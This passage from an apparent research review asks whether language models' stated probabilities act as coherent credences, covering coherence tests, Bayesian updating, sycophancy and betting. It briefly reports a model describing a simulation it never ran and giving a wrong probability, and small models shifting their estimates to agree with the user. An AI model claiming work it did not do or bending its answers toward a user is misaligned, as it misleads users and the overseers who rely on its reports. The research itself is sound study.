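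Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's remaining incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. The links between questions matter more. Adding questions that each involve two stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised its incoherence score by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower the score, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Sets whose answers had to satisfy an additional sum constraint scored about 0.001 higher for two stocks and 0.002 higher for two days.

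### Irrelevant notes and shared prompts

Andrews and Sarkar then added to the prompt a short note from the person requesting the forecast. One version mentioned that the person had drunk coffee that morning, and another that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B's answers significantly less coherent, and the worst raised its incoherence score roughly tenfold. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person guessed "around 70%" but admitted to knowing little about forecasting.

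A note could reasonably change a forecast, since someone's optimism might be weak evidence that a stock will rise. But the same note accompanied all 14 questions, so a model that treated it as evidence should have moved from one coherent set of probabilities to another. The guess of 70% accompanied both "the return will be below −1" and "the return will not be below −1", and a model that moved both answers towards 70% would have been responding to the number and not to any evidence it might provide about the stock. This is a weakness in the credence reading even for the most coherent of the 15 models, although a tenfold increase on 0.002 is only about two percentage points.

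Asking about all 14 events in one prompt had the opposite effect and almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The remainder was about as large as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it.

As with the negation test, answers given together are weaker evidence, because a model that sees the whole list can choose numbers for the four ranges and add them to get the other ten. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which uses Dutch books on questions about future events, also describes coherence within one chat as the weaker hypothesis.

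### Two routes to the same probability

The law of total probability links a direct answer to an answer reached by considering cases. If exactly one of the cases $z$ holds, then

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether models obey this law when they must infer the cases from records. In one item, three invented news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt gives each source's track record but doesn't say whether the source is careful or careless. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open.

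From these records, the probability that the Gazette is careful works out at 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure is therefore

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

Potash asks the model for each of these probabilities in a separate call and compares its direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The gap is the difference between the two in log-odds. If a model's other answers implied 0.307 but its direct answer was 0.35, the gap would be about 0.20. The test compares the model's answers only with one another, so a model can pass even if its answers are wrong. Potash also left out items whose correct probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where it is easy to look coherent.

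GPT-6.1 Sol had an average gap of 0.08 and Claude Opus 5.5 of 0.12, which come to less than two percentage points each. The other five models had larger gaps, up to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

These results count against two alternatives to a probability. One is the exaggerating scale $g$ described earlier, which passes every negation test. In the textile example, $g$ would turn the direct answer of 0.307 into 0.16, while the exaggerated answers about the Gazette would imply 0.24. The gap would be about 0.46, far above the averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

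The items about the Gazette can't rule out a two-sided agreement scale, because with only two cases it gives the same numbers as probabilities do. In other items, an engineer knows that a pump has one of three faults and wants the chance that it will fail within 30 days. If the faults are equally likely and the chance of failure is 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the fault, the overall chance is 30%. On an agreement scale, each fault would get 50%, so the answers about faults would imply 45%, a gap of 0.65. On items of this kind that described the evidence in words, six of the seven models had average gaps between 0.04 and 0.11, and the seventh, GLM 5.3, averaged 0.28.

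### Separating rewording noise from lasting inconsistency

A gap can arise because a model's answers change with the wording of the question, so Potash asked some of the items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the gaps for one item are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, they average zero, so the answers are unstable but not consistently off in one direction. If the gap is 0.3 every time, the inconsistency persists across wordings.

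With only three wordings, some noise survives the averaging. If the variance between wordings of the same item is $\sigma^2$, the average of three has a variance of $\sigma^2/3$, which Potash subtracts. For $n$ comparisons with average gaps $\bar r_i$, the lasting inconsistency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}},$$

or zero if the quantity under the root is negative. The table gives the results in log-odds. The average gap comes from all 90 items and the other two columns from the reworded ones, where squaring gives more weight to large misses, so a model's lasting inconsistency can exceed its average gap.

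| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Lasting inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, while many of Gemini's stay on one side of zero. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM more. The samples are small, and the part of the gap that persists across wordings is statistically distinguishable from zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate of 0.00 is compatible with a true value of up to 0.14.

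For most of the models, the lasting inconsistency varied from item to item, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not remove it. More reasoning did not reduce it either. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the least reasoning per answer, and when a model reasoned for different lengths about two wordings of a question, the longer reasoning was no more coherent.

Occasionally, a gap arose because the model answered a different question from the one asked. One item described 300 batteries and asked how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, which is the correct probability for the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly (132 of 196 kept their capacity). But the technicians had used slow charging more often on batteries from the line that did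 better with it, so the right answer for a randomly chosen battery was lower, at 0.605. DeepSeek's other answers about the same batteries were correct and implied 0.605.

### Why large gaps mark less accurate answers

Potash's items have correct answers, so we can also compare the gaps with accuracy. When the direct and implied answers differ, at least one must be wrong by half the gap or more. Within each model, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers had an average error of 0.41 log-odds when the gap was at most 0.1, and 1.68 when it was above 0.5.

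A small gap is weaker evidence, because both routes can lead to the same wrong answer. A large gap doesn't show which answer is worse. When the gap was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. This matters for systems that combine many of a model's judgments. One such proposed system, LawZero's Scientist AI, prompted Potash to design the test.

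### Estimates for a whole and its parts

The law of total probability also applies to populations, where the cases are groups of people and $P(z)$ is each group's share of the population. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a population in two, described the resulting groups to a model, and combined its estimates for the groups into an estimate for everyone. Frontier models often gave a different number when asked about the whole population directly. When the model answered as a member of each group, the combined estimates were often closer to data from real people than the direct ones. Wolf and colleagues call this pattern the macro fallacy.

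This is a problem for anyone who takes the direct percentage as the model's credence, since the model's answers about the parts then imply a better number. But in Potash's study, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one on only 39% to 49% of the items, depending on the model.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model in Potash's study, is much less consistent when it has to guess. *Same Place, Different Answer* (Shah, Joshi and Joshi, 2026) asked it for the populations of 30 census tracts around Chicago and, separately, of the block groups that make up each tract. These are counts, not probabilities, but the block groups must still add up to the tract. Their sums differed from the model's own tract estimates by a median of 12%, whereas variation between runs alone would have produced about 5%.

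Shah and colleagues attribute the errors to the model sensibly moving its estimate towards a typical size for that kind of area when it is unsure. Suppose a tract has five block groups of 900 people each, and the model guesses 1,200 for each because that is more typical. Its block group estimates then total 6,000, even if it correctly estimates 4,500 for the whole tract. In a larger study of three GPT settings, the sums rose relative to the tract estimates as the number of block groups increased, as this explanation predicts. When a tract contained only one block group, and so covered the same area, the models' estimates were 17% to 29% lower if the prompt called it a block group than if it called it a tract.

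Statistical regressions that estimated one area at a time failed in a similar way. A set of numbers can therefore be incoherent even when each is a reasonable estimate on its own. Similarly, the Bayesian Sampler's pull towards 50% produces totals above 100% even when the underlying credence is coherent. The failure shows that we can't combine the estimates as they stand, but it doesn't show that they measure something other than population.

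Jev's answers about a whole and its parts can also conflict, even though its probabilities for any one multiple-choice question sum to 100%. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, asked it to sort requests and questions into broad categories and, separately, into the specific labels within them. Making the two sets of answers agree on the broad categories would require moving an average of 22% to 35% of the total probability, depending on the dataset.

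### From calculations to contested claims

Models come closest to coherence when they can calculate the answer. On items that split a claim into several parts, GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.012 when the prompt stated every number and 0.164 when the prompt used phrases such as "almost always". For Claude Opus 5.5 the gap rose from 0.046 to 0.230, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 from 0.38 to 0.80.

The near-perfect results on calculable items support reading the model's percentages on those items as probabilities. The model wrote numbers that work as probabilities, in separate conversations and on questions with uncertain outcomes, which an agreement score would not do. But correct answers to linked questions always fit one distribution, so a model that does each calculation correctly will be coherent even if it had no opinion about the textile plant beforehand. A student can likewise calculate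 a probability in an exercise about loaded dice without having any beliefs about those dice. These results therefore don't show that the model has a settled credence to report when there is nothing to calculate.

The stock questions are in between. A model can count how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range, and if it used those shares for every answer, its answers would add up exactly. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar gave it the counts. It became much less coherent when they told it to do the counting itself and then apply its judgment, or when they added a news headline about the company. A plausible explanation is that the model judged each of the 14 events separately and did not adjust the others to match. For returns two, five or ten years ahead, its score was 0.007 to 0.008, which is three to four times its next-day score but still below one percentage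 point.

With a vague claim, such as "the housing reform was a success", coherence also requires the model to interpret the claim the same way each time. In one conversation it might judge success by the number of homes built, and in another by rents. Both percentages could then be reasonable probabilities, but of different things, so they would not have to fit together.

The test is also harder to apply to contested claims, because de Finetti's theorem treats each percentage as the price of a ticket that pays out in definite circumstances. If people agree on all the facts about rents and construction but still disagree about whether the reform was a success, nobody can say when the ticket should pay out. A stated 70% might then reflect how well the word "success" fits the facts, which is closer to endorsement than to uncertainty about what happened. An experimenter could still run the negation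 test, but a partition test needs a list of alternatives of which exactly one is true, and there may be no such list for a claim like this.

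## Do the percentages change with evidence as probabilities should?

A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% should change that number when the barometer falls, by an amount that depends on what they already believed about barometers and rain. Prior beliefs therefore constrain how a probability should change with new evidence, but an endorsement score doesn't have to follow this rule.

### Two meanings of Bayesian updating

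One demand concerns percentages that a model holds at the same time. They should satisfy Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(E \mid A)\,P(A) + P(E \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}.$$

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of rain, and gives the barometer a 70% chance of falling before a rainy day and a 20% chance before a dry one. Its stated chance of rain when the barometer falls should then be 0.21/(0.21 + 0.14), or 60%.

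The other requirement, conditionalization, is that once the barometer has actually fallen, the stated chance of rain should equal the earlier conditional answer. A model could meet either requirement without the other. It might give 60% for the hypothetical question, consistent with its earlier answers about barometers, and then 80% when told that the barometer has fallen. Or it might give 80% both times, which satisfies conditionalization but contradicts those earlier answers.

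A language model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so "learning" that the barometer has fallen means that the prompt now contains a sentence saying so. Most experimenters ask for the starting probability and the probabilities of the evidence in some prompts, present the evidence in another, and compare the model's answer with the result from Bayes' theorem. This tests both demands at once, so a failure doesn't show which one the model violated.

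### The second piece of evidence

Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and two independent pieces of evidence arrive, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1, so the probability should rise to 75% and then 90%. A strength-of-endorsement score could instead average the impressions each piece gives. Each piece alone makes the claim look 75% likely, so the score would stay at about 75% when the second piece arrived.

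| Scale | Start | After one piece | After two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Average of impressions | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Exaggerated probability (the scale $g$ described earlier) | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Two-sided agreement with three labels | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The agreement scale passes this test. With three possible labels, a score of 50% corresponds to a probability of 33%, which the two pieces of evidence raise to 60% and then 82%. Each piece triples the probability odds, and because the agreement formula multiplies those odds by a constant, it triples the agreement odds too. To distinguish this scale from a probability, an experimenter needs evidence that rules out an alternative, such as the news that ward C was closed.

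A model may also be right to stay at 75% after a second piece of evidence. If two newspapers copied the same agency report, for example, the second adds no new information. The experimenter therefore has to make clear that the pieces are independent.

### Updates in token probabilities

Two studies from 2025 measured updating through token probabilities, so they bear only indirectly on stated percentages. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had no training as chat assistants, using sentences for them to complete. In one example, the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers". The observed update is how much this sentence raises the probability of "My favourite author is Jane Austen" relative to the same sentence about William Shakespeare. The expected update comes from the reverse question, which is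 how much more likely the words "social observers" are after Austen's name than after Shakespeare's. For two authors $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$,

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \ln\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \ln\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

Bayes' theorem makes the two equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them, here over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation:

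$$\text{BCC} = \text{Corr}(\Delta_{\text{expected}}, \Delta_{\text{observed}}).$$

It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model about a hundred times as large. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91.

However, a correlation ignores the overall size of the updates. A model that always moved a third as far as it should would still have a BCC of 1. All the models moved too little. Their observed updates rose by only about 0.3 to 0.5 for each unit of expected update. If "social observers" were four times as likely after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, a model with a slope of 0.46 would multiply the odds by about 1.9 instead of 4.

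An earlier version of the study used the average squared difference between the two updates and reached the opposite conclusion, that larger models were less coherent. Imran and colleagues came to prefer the correlation because a model that gave every token the same probability would have expected and actual updates of zero, so its error would be zero although it had learned nothing. This is a good reason to distrust the error measure, but the correlation shows only that larger models' updates follow the expected pattern more closely, not that they are closer to the right size.

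Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, used 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. They showed a model a random part of each record, such as the number of pregnancies and the glucose level, and told it to answer "T" if the patient would be classified as diabetic and "F" if not. They measured the probability the model gave "T" relative to "F". They had also tried asking for percentages, but the models often refused, probably because of safety training. After the first answer, they revealed the rest of the record and asked again. Separately, they measured the probability the model gave the new information for a diabetic and for a non-diabetic patient, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second probability of "T" should have been.

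The average squared difference between the actual and calculated answers was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent of seven models, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A value of 0.06 corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 percentage points, and 0.25 to 50 points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model now had the whole record.

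That does not necessarily mean the models understood the patients less well. Suppose the extra measurements raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, but also raised the probability of its chosen letter from 0.70 to 0.98. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.21 to 0.24. A prompt that allows only "T" or "F" could plausibly produce such extreme values, because the token probability measures how strongly the model favors a letter. The same model might state 75% if it could write a number.

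### Stated probabilities, with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues mainly studied probabilities that models write out. They first tested coherence with 30 sets of linked questions about future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain rating. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma 4 31B. These figures count any inconsistency, however small.

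The difference matters for any test of conditionalization. If a model gives 60% in one conversation and 70% in another where the prompt includes new evidence, some of the change might have happened without the evidence. An experimenter therefore needs to repeat the original question in a fresh conversation as a control. Filbry and colleagues recommend that systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their probabilities across conversations.

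They then tested updating in an invented world of proteins. The prompt gave each protein's starting probability and the distribution of measurements it would produce, so the correct answer could be calculated. In one example, four proteins were equally likely at first, and the measurement was −1.4657. Xylocorein was about 29 times as likely as Nebulase to produce this value, which practically ruled out the other two proteins. With reasoning switched off, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7%. The correct values are 96.7% and 3.3%, so the model shifted the log-odds between the two proteins only about a sixth as far as it should have. With reasoning switched on, it gave exactly the correct values.

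In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, and the usual method is to simulate many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method but could not run code. It described a simulation as if it had run one, and gave 84.7% to a protein whose correct probability was 26.1%. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave that protein 26.6%.

The experimenters also had models play Twenty Questions, asking yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. After each answer, the model judged how compatible each candidate was with all the answers so far, and the experimenters rescaled these judgments to sum to 1. This time the likelihoods came from the model's own judgments about each animal and question, rather than being supplied. Reasoning again brought the updates much closer to those Bayes' theorem requires, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up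 to ten questions.

The protein results show that current models can calculate an update when they have the numbers and enough space to work through them. As with the textile plant in the previous section, the calculation doesn't require a prior opinion about proteins. Twenty Questions is better evidence of a credence, because the model has to supply the likelihoods itself. But compatibility with the answers is naturally a kind of support score, and the experimenters, not the model, turned it into a distribution.

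Results from less mathematical settings are mixed. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment in which people judged someone's occupation after learning that the person had performed surgery. Two models gave answers close to the Bayesian ones, but their answers changed substantially with the order of the questions. Their estimates of how likely a nurse is to perform surgery were also extreme. If a model says that nurses practically never perform surgery, it should be nearly certain that someone who did isn't a nurse, almost whatever its starting probability. An answer near 100% is then easy to get right, so it is a weak test of how well the model weighs evidence.

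Evidence that requires interpretation can have too little effect on a model's stated percentages. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama 3.1 70B about its opponent's hand in poker 1,084 times. Its answers were slightly closer to the probabilities based on the cards alone than to those that also accounted for how the opponent had played.

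*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a version of the BCC to compare the beliefs that models stated over many rounds of a game with the beliefs that researchers read from inside the models. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the stated ones, but they followed it less closely as play went on. So a model can update its stated number poorly even when its internal belief updates better, at least for a while. An overseer who sees only the text would miss the better update.

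### When breaking the rule gives a better answer

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence. They measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, a quantity they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the Bayesian benchmark came from the model's own elicited probabilities for four fixed hypotheses, not from an outside answer. Some ways of asking produced nearly Bayesian updates. With others, the model seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, and it often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

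If a model's likelihoods are wrong, an answer that contradicts them can be more accurate than one that follows from them. Suppose two independent pieces of evidence are each three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, but the model estimates nine times. Starting from 50%, Bayes' theorem gives 99% with the model's estimates and 90% with the correct ones. If the model answered 88%, it would contradict its own estimates but be much closer to the correct answer.

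Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is mistaken. If so, the final percentage may be the most trustworthy of the conflicting numbers. Similarly, people are better at judging whether a patient looks ill than at estimating how often healthy people have a particular combination of symptoms. The conflict still counts against the idea that all the percentages come from one coherent set of credences, because the likelihoods would then be consistent with the final percentage.

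### Changes that should not be predictable

Another test doesn't use likelihoods. If you can predict that tomorrow's evidence will raise your credence, you should raise it today. So a rational credence may rise or fall, but its expected future value equals its current value. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a test comes out positive 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result, which has a 40% chance, raises the probability to 75%. A negative result, which has a 60% chance, lowers it to 33.3%. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 50, which is the starting percentage. If a model would raise its percentage whichever result it saw, its percentages would not be changing as probabilities should, even if each increase looked reasonable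 on its own.

The squared change in the probability $p$ should also equal, on average, the fall in $p(1-p)$, which measures the remaining uncertainty. In the example, both are 0.042. If a model's percentages swing back and forth without ending up closer to 0% or 100%, they have moved too much.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used both tests on reasoning models searching for good solutions to biochemistry problems. Prior information had helped the models less than expected. The tests ruled out the explanation that the models relied too heavily on this information and ignored the data. Instead, the models appeared to overwrite most of their initial beliefs at the first step, and their later updates were better calibrated. If stated percentages behave the same way, a user cannot rely on them to give early information its proper weight once new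 results arrive.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test by having models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all the previous answers in view. A model's own answers contain no new evidence about the question, so the probabilities should not drift on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, they drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers measured the token probability of each option, so the drift might reflect the unusual instruction to produce a list of answers. Starting the list with five random answers from ordinary prompts largely removed the drift.

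### Evidence or pressure

A user's opinion can also change the percentage without being good evidence. If a user says "I'm sure it was Chicago", the model might reasonably raise its credence in Chicago a little, because the user could know something. If the user repeats this three times without giving a new reason, the credence should hardly move again. But if the percentage is an endorsement score, indicating how firmly the model will stand behind a statement in this conversation, we should expect it to keep rising as the user insists.

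*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, from a reasonable response to an opinion. It asked models for percentages on how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it would be acceptable in a certain country. Each question came in three versions. The first gave only the evidence, the second added that someone with a common first name, such as Emma, believed the outcome would occur, and the third replaced the name with "I". If the opinion matters only as evidence, and nothing suggests that the user is better informed than Emma, "I believe" should change the percentage as much as "Emma believes" does.

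The table shows the average shifts in log-odds when the models stated a percentage directly. BayesSFT and BayesDPO are two kinds of additional training.

| Model | Shift for a named person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
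| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B after BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B after BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 |

A further shift of 0.62 in log-odds would raise 60% to 74%, while a shift of 0.08 would raise it only to 62%. GPT-4o mini's answers responded mostly to somebody holding the opinion, which could be a reasonable use of evidence. Llama 3.2 3B's answers shifted with the user's opinion but not the named person's, which is hard to explain if they express a credence that responds to information.

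A single "I believe" is milder than insistence, so these figures may understate how far a persistent user could move the percentages. A model could also keep the same credence and change only what it says, as people do when they give in to social pressure. The result shows that the percentage does not reflect credence alone, and for the two small Llama models it fits an endorsement score better. The two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the user only a little extra weight.

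Atwell and colleagues also compared the percentages with the values Bayes' theorem gives from the models' own stated starting probabilities and likelihoods. Before the user expressed an opinion, the typical error ranged from about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. The user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had already moved too far, but usually reduced it when the model had moved too little, because the opinion happened to push the percentage in the right direction. An overseer who looked only at the average error could therefore miss the sycophancy.

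The numbers were less consistent when the prompt asked how many times out of ten the model would call the statement true than when it asked for a percentage. The average error rose from about 31 points with percentages to 43 with frequencies.

### Can training turn the score into a credence?

BayesSFT trains a model on its own answers that best satisfied Bayes' theorem, and teaches it to give those answers whether or not the prompt includes an opinion. BayesDPO trains the model to prefer the more Bayesian of two candidate answers. Both methods greatly reduced the extra weight that Llama 3.2 1B gave to the user's opinion. But after BayesSFT, a named person's opinion moved the number by 0.66, whereas before training it had hardly any effect. The combined effect of an opinion from the user fell only from 1.16 to 0.78, so opinions in general still had a large effect.

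Training a model to agree with Bayes' theorem is also not enough by itself to create a credence. A model would satisfy the theorem perfectly if it called every piece of evidence equally likely whether the claim was true or false, and never changed its percentage. These two methods rule out this solution by fixing the likelihoods in advance, but they still reward a relation between a few numbers, which a model could learn as a rule for writing percentages.

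In an October 2026 experiment, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues studied language models that recommend flights (*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*). In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops stay the same across rounds, so the model can infer them from the user's choices.

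Earlier researchers had built a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which keeps a probability for every possible set of user preferences and updates those probabilities exactly. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that it recommended the right flight 81% of the time and that ordinary language models did much worse. The researchers then trained one copy of a model to imitate the assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another to give the flight the user chose.

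For Gemma 2 9B, the copy trained to imitate the assistant agreed with it on 84% of new recommendations, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the correct answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues then asked whether the imitating copy also had beliefs about the user and relied on them. Probes could approximately recover the assistant's probabilities from the middle layers of both copies, and did so more accurately for the imitating copy.

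Next, they altered the activations to insert a belief, for example that the user strongly prefers cheap flights. If a model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change exactly when the assistant's would. The imitator's recommendations matched what the new belief implied 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. The other copy's matched only 52% of the time, so it seems to have held information about the user that it barely used in this way. A random alteration of the same size had almost no effect.

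Finally, they calculated the best recommendation from the beliefs the probes recovered. For the imitator, the calculated recommendation matched the assistant's 86% of the time, hardly more often than the model's own recommendation did (84%). For the other copy, calculating the recommendation this way raised agreement from 69% to 78%. The imitator therefore used its beliefs almost fully, and its remaining errors came mainly from inaccurate beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues still do not call it a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because it only partly met the requirements for using beliefs.

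In this case, the training did more than fix the arithmetic. The imitator has an internal state that carries graded information about the user, changes with the evidence and influences its choices, which are the main things a credence should do. But the state concerns one narrow subject, and the model outputs a recommendation, not a percentage. An experimenter could test whether the state also affects the model's stated percentages by inserting a belief about the user and asking how likely the user is to prefer the cheapest flight. If only the recommendation changed, the model would have something like a credence that its percentage did not reflect.

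## Do models bet and decide as their percentages imply?

A credence guides choices, so a model that gives rain a 30% chance should accept some bets on rain and refuse others. The payoffs determine which. Suppose a bet wins $r$ points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not. For someone who gives the event a probability of $p$, the average gain is $pr - (1-p)$, which is positive when

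$$p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

A bet that wins four points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 20%. At 30% it gains half a point on average, and at 10% it loses half a point.

The same threshold applies to decisions other than bets. If failing to test a sick patient is four times as bad as testing a healthy one, a doctor should order the test whenever the probability of disease is above 20%. If a quiz gives one point for a right answer, deducts $\lambda$ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining, answering raises the expected score when the probability of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is the same formula with $r = 1/\lambda$.

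### What a refused bet can mean

Suppose a model states 40% but refuses a bet that wins two points or loses one, which is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 33%. Its credence might be lower than 40%. It might also be risk-averse. If losing a point matters twice as much to it as winning one, the threshold for a bet that wins $r$ points or loses one rises from $1/(r+1)$ to $2/(r+2)$, which is 50% here, so it should refuse. Or it might have learned in training to turn down anything that looks like gambling, in which case the refusal isn't evidence about the event.

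One response is to measure the model's attitude to risk separately. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. A risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average payoff, would switch to the sure amount at about 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, which is risk-averse. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality. Most of the recent models they tested are close to neutral, so a refusal to bet by one of these models is better evidence about its credence than a refusal by GPT-4.1.

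Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 are exceptions. Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to the subject of the choice. Its switching point also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts. Opus 5.5 refused very often.

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found that, under almost every prompt and level of reasoning tested, models' risk-aversion scores on lotteries did not predict their choices in realistic dilemmas. This suggests that a model's risk aversion on lotteries can't be used to correct for risk aversion in its other bets.

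A risk-averse model will have a higher threshold for accepting a bet than the formula gives, but it should still accept more bets as its percentage rises or as the payoff improves. If its choices respond to neither, its attitude to risk is a poor explanation for them.

### Betting against a stated forecast

Pal and colleagues, whose diabetes experiment appeared in the previous section, also tested how seven models bet on 366 open questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They asked each model for its probability that an event would happen. Separately, they gave the model the market's probability and $100, and told it to form its own estimate and bet accordingly.

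In one version the model had to maximise the logarithm of its money. If the market price of "yes" is $m$ and the model's probability $p$ is higher, the best stake for this goal is a fraction $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of its money. With a price of 45.4% and a probability of 55.4%, that is $18.30 out of $100. In another version the model had to maximise its average winnings.

The direction of a bet is more telling than its size, which is easy to get wrong. If a model's stated probability is above the market's, it should bet on "yes", and otherwise on "no". No model did this more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When the goal was logarithmic, most of the models' bets were further from the ideal than staking nothing or betting as though every event had a 50% chance.

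The directions the models chose under the two goals had a correlation of about 85–90%, so they were not betting at random. They could also generally do the arithmetic. When Pal and colleagues offered them bets on a fair coin at the wrong odds, every model except Gemma 2 9B consistently chose the right side.

But the coin test can't detect one kind of mistake. Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance and the market gives it 30%. The model should bet on "yes", because the ticket is underpriced by its own estimate, but a careless bettor would pick "no" as the more likely outcome. A fair coin has no more likely outcome, so the same bettor could get the coin right and many of the Metaculus questions wrong. Also, the coin prompt that Pal and colleagues reproduce contains a worked example for each side, while their sample Metaculus prompt has one only for "yes". The mismatch could come from a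 poor betting strategy or from a stated probability that has little to do with the model's choices.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested a simpler decision and reached a more favourable conclusion. They offered models a series of nine contracts to solve programming problems. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1, so a contract was worth accepting if the chance of success was above 50%. They chose problems so that each model could solve about half of them, so a model that accepted every contract would break even.

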